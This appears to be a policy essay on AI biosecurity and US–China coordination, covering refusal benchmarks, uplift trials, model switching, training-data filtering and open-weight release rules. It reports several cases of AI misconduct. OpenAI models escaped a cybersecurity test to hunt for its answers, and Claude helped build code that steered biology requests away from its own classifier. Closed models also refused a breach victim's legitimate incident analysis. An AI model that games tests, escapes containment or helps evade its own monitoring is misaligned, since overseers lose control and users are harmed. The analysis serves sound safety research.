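Every open-weight model scored in the lower half of the range. The two strictest came from OpenAI and GLM-5.2 was third. The other Chinese open-weight models all refused less than a third of the dangerous prompts. This supports the claim that Chinese models refuse much less often than the leading closed US ones. The earlier worked example uses the rates for the strictest American developer (95 percent) and the strictest Chinese model (33 percent), and typical rates are lower in both countries.

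Refusal rates depend less on a model's nationality than the headline suggests. Mistral's models, from France, refused about a tenth of the prompts. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not cover them, though whether that matters depends on how capable they are. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3, an American model, refused fewer than 30 percent. Some closed American models also refused fewer prompts than GLM-5.2, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, at 28.1 percent. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1 percent, somewhat more than GLM-5.2 but far fewer than Anthropic's larger models. Marshall and colleagues attribute these low rates to Anthropic's decision to concentrate its strongest protections on its most capable models.

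Comparing the lowest refusal rate with the highest is misleading, because the models with the lowest rates were mostly older, smaller or open-weight. GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model when Z.ai released it, and it was also the strictest Chinese model, so someone who chooses the most capable open model doesn't also get the most permissive one. This is only partly reassuring, because other capable Chinese models from the spring of 2026, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, refused less than 30 percent of the time.

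The comparison also favours closed models, because their scores include the effect of any filter the developer runs. For example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a refusal rate of 45.5 percent in May 2026, and none of those refusals came from a filter in Google's service. By July the rate had risen to 73.5 percent, and almost all of the refusals came from a filter. Comparing built-in safeguards alone would require testing closed models with their filters off, which would probably shrink the difference between the two groups.

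Marshall and colleagues found Google's change when they repeated the test on four leading closed models on July 2, some weeks after the first run, with the same prompts and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 28 points, while GPT-5.5 fell by 15, from 67.2 to 52.3 percent, and xAI's Grok 4.20 fell by 12, from 80.2 to 68.0. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95 percent. On the harmless prompts all four moved by about two points or less, so Google made its model much stricter with almost no effect on ordinary users.

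A common standard would therefore need to require further tests of closed models after release, while a test of an open-weight model stays valid as long as people use the same published weights.

Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in one theme, whose subject Marshall and colleagues keep secret. That theme accounted for 42 to 45 percent of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models let through. A gap this widespread probably arose because developers on both sides had not thought of the subject as dangerous, rather than from a Chinese or American policy. A shared list of dangerous subjects would be an easy way to fix that, and both sides would gain from it without giving anything up.

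The test's makers acknowledge its limits. It uses single messages, so it doesn't show how a model would respond over a long conversation, in another language or to someone trying to trick it. A developer with access to the prompts could train a model to pass, although SecureBio holds some prompts back to detect this. The line between dangerous and harmless also depends on specialists' judgement.

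### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

CAISI tested the models on its own unpublished set of sensitive biology questions. AI graders judged how often each model fully complied with a request, and CAISI also measured how much of the relevant detail each answer contained. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. Its answers also contained more detail than the American models' answers. Z.ai reported no safeguard results of its own.

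CAISI's ordering matches BioTIER's, which is reassuring because the two teams wrote their questions separately. However, the two tests share a bias. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with their developers' filters on, but it downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers with nothing added. CAISI warns that the results could differ on Z.ai's own service or another company's. The test therefore measures what someone running a private copy would experience, which is the case the argument against coordination is about, rather than what an ordinary customer of Z.ai would.

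CAISI also tried publicly known methods for getting around refusals. GLM-5.2 was moderately resistant to them, and they often made its answers less detailed. Because people can also remove refusals from a model they have downloaded, CAISI treats its results as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set. It refused a third of the prompts in BioTIER, but these results need not conflict, because the two tests used different kinds of requests. CAISI saw a similar split in cyber, where GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but none of ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on software. CAISI didn't run an equivalent biology test, so it is unclear whether refusal rates on biology questions also hold for longer tasks. If they don't, a common standard that tested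 only questions would miss the more serious kind of help.

### Whether an answer helps anyone

A refusal test counts every substantive answer as a failure, even if the answer is wrong. Marshall and colleagues say their refusal rates set an upper bound on access to information, and CAISI says its test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy. A model that gives poor answers to 90 percent of dangerous questions may be less dangerous than one that gives good answers to 10 percent of them. To find out whether the answers help, researchers have to compare how people do on a task with and without a model.

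*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the steps of a virology procedure. The team randomly assigned them to work with language models or with the internet alone. The trial was preregistered, and the investigators did not know which participants had language models.

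Only 5.2 percent of the group with language models completed the core sequence, against 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference of about one person with around 75 people in each group. The researchers found no statistically significant benefit overall. When they pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

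The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists over a summer, but weak evidence that they gave no help. The interval for their effect runs from a moderate reduction in performance to more than a doubling. So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion.

Closed US models have improved a lot since mid-2025, so the trial shows little about what they can do now. It is more relevant to open Chinese models, which had roughly reached the mid-2025 US level of general ability by spring 2026, when CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5. The trial suggests that novices using open models of that generation would have gained modestly at most in the laboratory. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are stronger, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with them.

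People gain much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. They still did worse than the models working alone, which suggests that the novices sometimes overrode correct answers or asked the wrong questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls the fourfold figure informative but cautions that it should be read with the limits of such benchmarks in mind. It argues that regulators should give weight to benchmark scores where there is also evidence of ability in experiments.

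Experts may gain more than novices from AI models, because they can spot a bad answer and have laboratory experience. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write plans for demanding virology problems. Those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. The graders judged that even the best plans were not fully workable. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which experienced biologists carry out such work in a real laboratory, with or without a model. The largest gap in the evidence therefore concerns the people who could do the most with an open model and would be least likely to need its help with the basics.

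## What a refusal costs someone who can switch models

The case against coordination also depends on people being able to take a refused request to another model easily. The strongest evidence that they can comes from BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal test. Marshall and colleagues calculated how many of its 398 dangerous prompts someone could get answered by trying each one on model after model. They counted a model as answering a prompt unless it refused in at least seven of ten runs.

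| Models asked | Prompts answered | Share of 398 |
|---|---|---|
| The least restrictive model alone | 379 | 95.2 percent |
| Two permissive models | 384 | 96.5 percent |
| Six models | 388 | 97.5 percent |
| Four leading closed US models | about 240 | about 60 percent |

Someone who can switch models gains little by trying more of them, because the least restrictive one already answers almost every prompt. Trying five more models gets answers to only nine more prompts, and all 52 models refuse the remaining ten.

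A person who asks every model fails only on the prompts that all of them refuse. Marshall and colleagues found that strict models tend to refuse nearly everything that lenient ones refuse, and many other prompts too. The prompts that every model refuses are therefore roughly the few that the most lenient model refuses. The strict models' extra refusals don't stop anyone willing to try another model. Hirshleifer's dyke follows the same minimum rule, since its lowest section determines how well everyone is protected.

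The four closed models fit the rule less well. In the July retest they refused 95, 74, 68 and 52 percent of the dangerous prompts. If their refusals overlapped perfectly, all four would refuse the same 52 percent. If the refusals were independent, all four would refuse only about 25 percent, the product of the four rates. The actual figure was about 40 percent, so a user who switches among closed models gets past more refusals than one who uses only the most permissive. US companies could reduce that advantage by agreeing on what to refuse, with or without an agreement with China.

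These figures show how easy it is to get an answer, but not whether the answer is good. Marshall and colleagues describe the attacker's task as finding the most capable model that will answer a particular request. They think this takes no technical expertise beyond knowing which models exist.

### A company that switched

In one well-documented case, Hugging Face switched models after the break-in described earlier. OpenAI models that had escaped from a cybersecurity test searched Hugging Face's systems for the test's answers between 9 and 13 July 2026. Its staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant sending a model real attack commands and malicious code.

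Hugging Face staff first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). They then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and that running the model in-house also meant the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

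The refusals didn't protect anyone here, because the attack was already over and the person asking was the victim. They did lead a large company to keep a Chinese model ready, and Hugging Face now advises other defenders to vet a capable model before an incident. If many firms do this, excessive refusals will have moved legitimate users to models with weaker safeguards, whose use US developers can't monitor. Hugging Face added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

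The Hugging Face episode concerns hacking, and its lesson applies only partly to biology. Someone investigating a break-in has to handle the attacker's tools in bulk, so their requests look just like an attacker's. Few biologists are in that position, and even the strictest models in BioTIER answered most of the harmless questions. Hugging Face also had servers, engineers and long experience of running open models, so switching was far easier for it than it would be for most people.

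### Scientists who switched

The best evidence of switching in biology is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts but doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names and countries. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* calls the cases "potential plots", which goes further than the evidence. The newspaper reports that Anthropic couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate and erred on the side of caution.

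The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can help people design vaccines, but this project was planned for a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where the company doesn't offer it. When Claude refused a request, a fallback built by the platform's developer sent it to a competitor's model.

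Anthropic banned the accounts and told other AI companies and government authorities what it had found. The operator returned within days. The developer then changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a request Claude would normally reject reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developer had told it was a way to deal with excessive refusals.

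A refusal barely hindered the scientists on this platform, because software looked for another model that would comply. Yet the platform went to considerable trouble to keep its access to Claude, and Claude later helped edit the virus project's research outputs. This suggests that the more permissive models did not fully replace Claude, at least for work that Claude would do.

In the second case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this subject on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Both had refused far fewer of BioTIER's dangerous prompts than Anthropic's larger models. Anthropic estimated that the two models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study planning, and much less help than a stronger model would have.

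This is the clearest example of a refusal limiting what someone could do, but Anthropic was judging its own safeguards and couldn't see whether the researcher was also using other companies' models. By late April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was available to download and was probably stronger than Sonnet 4. The researcher may not have known about it, or may have used it without Anthropic knowing.

Safeguards did little to slow the other three cases. One customer had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, and the classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins largely without interference. Anthropic had designed the classifier mainly to keep novices away from known weapons of mass casualties, so it did not cover expert work on new compounds. A shared list of refusals would have the same gap unless it addressed such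 work separately. Anthropic now thinks that only verified users should have access to the strongest biological abilities.

### Running the largest models

Someone who leaves closed models has to run an open one or pay a company that does. The largest open models need far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Thunder Compute, a firm that rents out AI hardware, estimates that Kimi K3 needs about 1.56 terabytes, as much as 49 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. The model uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, but the computer still has to hold all of them, as Dugan (2026) points out in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*.

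Northflank, another hosting company, repeats Moonshot's recommendation to use at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. That advice is for services with many customers, and a single user who accepts slower responses could manage with fewer. All three sources are companies that sell computing power, so they have some interest in making home use look difficult. Even so, running a private copy of the strongest open model requires expensive equipment and someone who knows how to set it up.

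Paying a host removes nearly all of that cost. Thunder Compute lists Kimi K3 at $3 per million tokens (words or parts of words) sent to the model and $15 per million tokens in its replies. An exchange with 5,000 tokens of question and background and a 1,000-token reply would cost 3 cents. Five thousand such exchanges, roughly the scale of the bird flu researcher's weeks of work, would cost $150. Kyle Chan similarly estimates, in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese experts, that a few hundred dollars buys access to models that outperform nearly all human programmers.

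### The chance of being noticed

Anyone who uses a host gives up privacy. The host can read requests, filter them and ask customers who they are, and many people who use open models do so through hosts. Hall cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many AI services, where seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight. There is little public evidence about how many hosts filter biology requests or check identities, so these obstacles are partly potential. They would be more reliable if governments required them, as some proposals suggest.

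Someone who moved to a hosted Chinese model to avoid an American company's monitoring could also have ended up under it anyway. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days in 2026 and showed them Claude's replies as if they came from Kimi. Anthropic could see enough of this traffic to conclude that one customer was probably linked to China's military. Anthropic says DeepSeek did something similar.

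Monitoring works even when the refusal fails. In the platform case, the classifier stopped a single grant application, which led Anthropic's investigators to a service with dozens of customers. The ban lasted only days, but Anthropic and the authorities learned about a research programme that governments might not otherwise have found. Google has also reported one case, in which a user tried to produce a guide to developing a biological weapon, according to *Trump-Xi Summit*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

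Strict refusals can also undermine monitoring. After the platform's developer routed sensitive requests away from Claude, Anthropic's classifier could no longer flag them. A refusal rule that only one country's companies follow moves the most suspicious requests to services that nobody may be monitoring. If hosts and developers in both countries refused such requests and monitored for them, the people they turned away would have fewer unmonitored services to use. Chan proposes that the two governments adopt common limits on what models will produce and share information about people who try to misuse them.

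### Whom the costs stop

A refusal hinders people with few resources the most, and they are often the least able to do harm. An untrained person acting on impulse will probably ask a familiar chatbot and may give up if it refuses. Such people are also easier to catch. Anthropic notes that openly stating a wish to cause harm is often a sign that the person isn't sophisticated.

However, an untrained person would probably fail even with the model's help, as nearly all the novices did in the 2025 laboratory trial. Stopping such people therefore prevents less harm than one would expect from how many there are, although newer models may help them more than the models in the trial did.

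A determined group can cope with most of the setbacks a refusal causes. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts how members of the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella in 1984. They did it without AI, using people, planning and a common bacterium. A similar group today could rent hardware, recruit someone to run a private copy of an open model, and try several models until one answered. The open model would still be less capable than the best closed one. Requests to a private copy wouldn't expose the group, but buying materials or recruiting specialists might.

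Refusals probably do the most good against people between these extremes, such as one person or a small group with a science degree, serious intent to do harm and no organisation behind them. This is close to the person described in Anthropic's lower threshold. They know enough to use good advice and would benefit from help when an experiment fails. They are unlikely to own the equipment for the largest open models, so they would have to choose between running a smaller model privately and using a hosted one whose provider might notice them. Nobody knows how many such people there are, so it is hard to say how much harm refusals prevent, but even a few could matter a great deal if the worst case is an epidemic.

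For someone who can switch models, a refusal also adds to obstacles outside AI. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings essays, argues that AI-assisted biological design is most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight, access to materials across borders and practical know-how shared online. A refusal that delays someone by two weeks matters more if they also have to get past a careful supplier.

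Refusals hinder governments the least, because they have their own scientists and computers. In his NTI article, Nathan Paxton examines why a state would want a biological weapon. These weapons are cheap and potentially devastating, but slow and unpredictable, so their military value isn't obvious. Paxton argues that a state's intentions depend heavily on how it sees its rivals. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders tend to assume the worst and carry suspicion from one area of rivalry into others.

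American politicians and AI executives talk about keeping China away from a technology that some of them think could end humanity. Chinese leaders might take this as a threat and revise their view of what the United States intends to do with biological weapons. Each side could then arm itself in response to the other's precautions, even if AI gave neither much help.

Paxton's argument is about perceptions and doesn't show that either government is planning such a weapon. It does suggest that common rules would have a benefit that the refusal figures can't measure. If companies in both countries refused the same requests and both governments could test this, each government would have a little less reason to see the other country's safeguards as a way of gaining an advantage. The reassurance would be limited, because testing public models doesn't show what a government does with private ones.

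### Cheaper hosting and smaller models

These costs may be temporary, since people are already looking for cheaper ways to run even the largest models. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post on Hugging Face, proposes running Kimi K3 on older server equipment instead of a cluster costing more than $100,000. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's account of the break-in said that four small desktop AI machines are enough for GLM-5.2. A proposal and a comment are weak evidence of what works well, and slow hardware would be frustrating for long tasks, but someone with a few private questions may not mind waiting.

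Smaller models lower the cost further. Thunder Compute recommends Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and K2.7 to customers who want to run a model themselves, and advertises suitable rented hardware from $1.09 an hour. Renting a machine is less private than using one at home because the company knows who is paying, though it doesn't necessarily see what the customer asks the model. It is unclear how much these smaller models can help with dangerous biology, since the published comparisons mostly concern the largest ones.

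The objection is right about money, which was already a weak barrier for anyone willing to use a hosting service. The loss of capability lasts longer, because a person who switches to an open model gives up whatever closed models gained during their lead, which Epoch AI estimates at about four months. But open models keep improving too, and once they are good enough for a particular harmful task, the lag no longer protects anyone from that task, even if closed models remain well ahead overall.

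The risk of exposure depends on whether private machines remain unable to run the strongest open models, and on what the developers of those models choose to publish. What developers publish may be changing in China. DeepSeek has published a framework that sets conditions for future releases and restricts when it will publish weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). If DeepSeek withheld a model's weights, people could use that model only through a service that can refuse requests and record them.

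## Whether a safeguard can last in a model anyone can download

The fourth premise of the case against coordination is that no agreement can help for long, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its built-in safeguards. The evidence supports this premise for refusals. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI concluded that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its refusals, however well the model resists attempts to trick it.

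Someone who wants a model without safeguards may not have to remove them. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of altered versions of advanced open models without their original safeguards, including hundreds made from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight release. As the earlier worked example showed, such copies reduce the benefit of stricter refusals by Chinese models.

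Refusals can also disappear by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for their own purposes, and standard tests often missed the change.

But the premise covers more than refusals. A developer can also limit what a model learns, or decide not to publish its weights.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

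Filtering the training data, unlike refusal training, is meant to stop a model from learning dangerous material at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text.

The team's filter had two steps. A program searched each document for terms on a list compiled from papers on dual-use biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 91 percent of the total, passed through. A small classifier could then check the rest and keep those it classified as harmless. The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so in the main stage of training it skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8 percent of the total. One version used the classifier in a shorter final stage. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the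 computing needed for training.

The team tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to biological threats. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the team built stricter versions. On one version, in which a model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge did not noticeably fall.

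The team then tried to teach the models the missing material through further training. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times what the best alternatives could withstand. Further training on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid one of the alternatives. This matters because thousands of people adapt open models for ordinary uses and could weaken a safeguard without meaning to.

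O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not much further training, and that anyone able to do a little could probably do a lot. They think finding the right text would be harder. The documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to assemble, and a dangerous collection would take more expertise. An attacker who already had suitable text could reverse the filter for less than $100 in computing, according to Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

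The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, about 400 times fewer than Kimi K3. The team had not trained them to hold conversations. The questions tested factual knowledge rather than the ability to plan or troubleshoot an experiment.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it gets later. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Many AI systems can now search the web, so they could find such passages themselves. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little because a person could have run the same search. This is true for a single fact but less convincing for a long project, where a model that reads and combines dozens of papers could save an expert weeks of work. Adding other safeguards to the filtered models helped against some attacks, but nothing the team tried withstood all the attacks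 in combination.

### What the 2026 studies add

Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers from UK AISI and SecureBio, studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences rather than human language. Scientists use them to predict how a protein will behave. Developers usually publish these models, and some already filter the training data. The makers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

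The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without filtering viral proteins out of the data. The filter worked better on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models made 99 percent of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36 percent on viral ones.

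Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability. The computing cost at most about $80, even for the largest model, and the data are mostly public. The cost rose threefold to sixfold when the model grew from 650 million to 3 billion parameters. If it kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model with a trillion parameters would cost about $20,000, though this is a crude extrapolation from one kind of model. That cost would deter a curious individual more than an organised group.

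Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering needs support from controls on the models or on the data needed to retrain them. They are more hopeful about controlling the data, because their models predicted a viral family's proteins well only after training on proteins from that family.

A stronger method may be possible. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also periodically trained the model against that material. Bringing a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one then took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. However, medicine was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and a model of that size is tiny by current standards. *The Open-Weight Problem* describes the field as promising but early and badly understudied.

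Filtering also withholds knowledge from people with legitimate uses for it. A closed model can respond differently to a verified virologist than to a stranger, but a filtered open model lacks the knowledge whoever is using it. In the protein study, the filter worked by making models worse at predicting viral proteins, which vaccine designers need to do. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text could have effects that ordinary tests don't detect. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) includes among its unanswered questions how filtering affects other fields and whether larger models need more extensive filtering because they learn more from less data.

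Maiwald and colleagues describe a possible compromise in which developers train a model so that its dangerous knowledge collects in a small part of its parameters, then remove that part before release. A company could publish the reduced version and offer the complete one to verified scientists through its own service, much as Anthropic sells Fable and Mythos with different safeguards.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

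The best public evidence on filtering the training data of a very large Chinese model concerns cyberattacks rather than biology. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3, and said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse of the published weights.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model got steadily better at hacking as training continued, though nobody had set out to teach it. The company traced this to security material in its general data and security tasks among its training exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming work. Moonshot then tested how often the model could exploit real software flaws, and compared it with a version trained with both left in. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

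| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 percent |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5 percent |

Filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but this reversed only about a sixth of the unfiltered version's 57-point improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker who wanted the strongest open model for this purpose could also have used DeepSeek's.

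Filtering might remove more in biology than in software. Much of the skill of finding software flaws comes from understanding software well, which ordinary coding data teaches. Knowledge about particular pathogens depends more on facts found in a limited number of documents, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on such knowledge. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro on top of K3. Judging from Maier's account, Moonshot filtered the later stages of training, so K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever K3 had learned from its original text.

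But the most useful help in biology may be more like programming than recalling facts. Working out why an experiment failed takes general scientific reasoning, which no developer would want to remove. A filtered model might lack dangerous facts but still reason well about them once someone supplied them. The evidence from Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore suggests that filtering reduces a dangerous ability, but not to a safe level, and that developers should measure the reduction instead of assuming it.

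Moonshot also said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). It said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

The rule would work poorly for biology. The limit rises whenever an American company sells a stronger closed model, even if the company protects it with classifiers and identity checks that a downloaded copy wouldn't have. Still, a leading Chinese developer chose to make its model worse at something dangerous and published the resulting loss in performance, which is more than most developers have done. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering their data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they judged the result.

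### Deciding whether and when to publish

Developers who keep a model's weights private don't need safeguards that survive tampering, because outsiders have no copy to tamper with. They can withhold the weights for a few weeks, from certain users, or indefinitely.

In July 2025, OpenAI briefly postponed gpt-oss for more safety tests. It published the model after concluding that even a version trained for misuse was not substantially more dangerous than what already existed. Özcan and colleagues point out that OpenAI decided this under its own rules, without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. A delay by one company achieves little if its competitors don't wait too.

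Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Outside testers could use an interval like this to examine a model while the developer can still change it, although twelve days is short for serious biological testing.

Özcan and colleagues propose stricter conditions for more capable models, with some weights going only to verified users for approved purposes. But one recipient who leaks the files ends the restriction for everyone. Licences are a weak defence against this. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta's terms prohibited military use, yet people working for the Chinese military allegedly used its models anyway.

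The strictest choice is to withhold the weights of any model above a certain level of biological ability. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* argues that publishing models that can substantially help with biological weapons would, in expectation, cause many deaths with present defences. Better screening of DNA orders would reduce the danger, and much stronger biological defences could eventually remove it. On this argument, the threshold should depend on how well the world can stop or survive an attack, so a model too dangerous to publish in 2026 might be safe to publish later.

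The order matters because a developer that withholds a model can still publish the weights later if the model turns out to be harmless, but a developer that publishes a dangerous model can't get the copies back. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes UK AISI's warning that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and a model's biological knowledge would be just as hard to withdraw.

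Waiting has drawbacks too. Researchers and small companies lose a tool they can inspect and adapt, and defenders may lose one they need, as Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2 showed. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* raises the concern that blanket or permanent restrictions would concentrate power and make society less resilient. It favors milder limits, such as giving defenders access first.

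The US government has considered restricting open weights before. *Policy Approaches*, a report from the Commerce Department's NTIA, warned that the risks would persist whatever the United States did unless other countries able to build such models restricted them too. It also noted the objection that the First Amendment might protect publishing weights as speech. Instead of restrictions, it proposed that the government monitor open models continuously and prepare to respond if the evidence of danger became strong enough. As with refusals, the warning about other countries is also a reason to act together with China.

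The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of some closed models but, according to The Next Web, doesn't cover open ones. MacCarthy argues that any government review should include open models, because developers should have to reduce a model's risks whether or not they publish its weights.

### Duties on hosts and download sites

Once a developer has published a model, governments can still regulate the companies that run it for others and the sites that distribute it. They could require hosts to filter biology requests, check who their customers are and keep records. The cost needn't be high. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A host could use a tool like this to screen requests to any model.

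Developers also have some power over hosts. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3's licence requires certain businesses selling access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could make biological filters a condition of that agreement. This would be easier to enforce than Meta's military ban, because a hosting business is a known company with customers to lose. But internal use doesn't require the agreement, so the condition wouldn't cover someone running a private copy.

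Download sites could refuse to host a new model until its developer had published safety tests, and could take down versions with the safeguards stripped out. Altered copies would probably move to less popular sites, so this would mainly affect casual users.

The Counterfactual introduces four graded levels of US policy intervention for open-weight models. All but the fourth would apply only if the government concluded, for example after standard tests of dual-use ability, that open-weight models posed an unacceptable risk. The author hopes that safeguards will improve enough to make the whole framework unnecessary. Making the stricter measures depend on evidence is sensible, but it leaves the government little time, because capable models may already be in circulation when the tests are finished.

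Congress has taken more interest in business use. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with the House's select committee on China. Its recommendations come under five headings:

- building an American alternative
- finding out which models are running
- sharing information about threats and strengthening defences
- imposing costs on companies that copy American models illicitly
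- setting lasting rules with allies

The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) compares Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American phone companies kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. The report's main worry is dependence, and it accuses China of trying to get US companies "addicted" to Chinese models.

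These measures would do little about a private individual with a downloaded copy. Knowing which models American businesses use might help the government impose duties on companies that host models, and sharing information could help hosts notice a customer another company has banned. But building an American alternative could make the biological risk worse if it also has open weights, because people can alter an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

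### What an agreement would have to cover

An agreement that covered only refusals would do little about people who look for a copy with the refusals removed. To address that risk, the two countries would need to judge an open-weight model by what a skilled team could get from it after trying to undo its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Developers would have to filter dangerous biology out of the data at every stage of training and report how much difference it made. Maier suggests asking other companies for the kind of comparison Moonshot published for hacking. If a developer also kept an unfiltered version for its own service, the agreement would have to cover who could use it.

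The two countries would also need a common threshold of biological ability above which their developers kept a model's weights private, even if the original model refused every dangerous request. Hosts in both countries would need similar duties. The threshold matters most because it is the only one of these terms that doesn't depend on what people do with a model after downloading it.

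## Marginal risk and the rules AI companies set themselves

A developer deciding whether to release a model can judge its total danger or only its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds given what people can already get. Several AI companies have written marginal risk into their safety policies, and some apply the weakest-link argument to their own decisions by reserving the right to relax their safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones.

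### Measuring risk against a baseline

Marginal risk is the risk with a new model minus the risk in some baseline without it. If the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1 percent with existing models and 1.1 percent once a new one is out, the absolute risk after release is 1.1 percent and the new model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note that marginal risk is easier to work with because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate absolute risk well.

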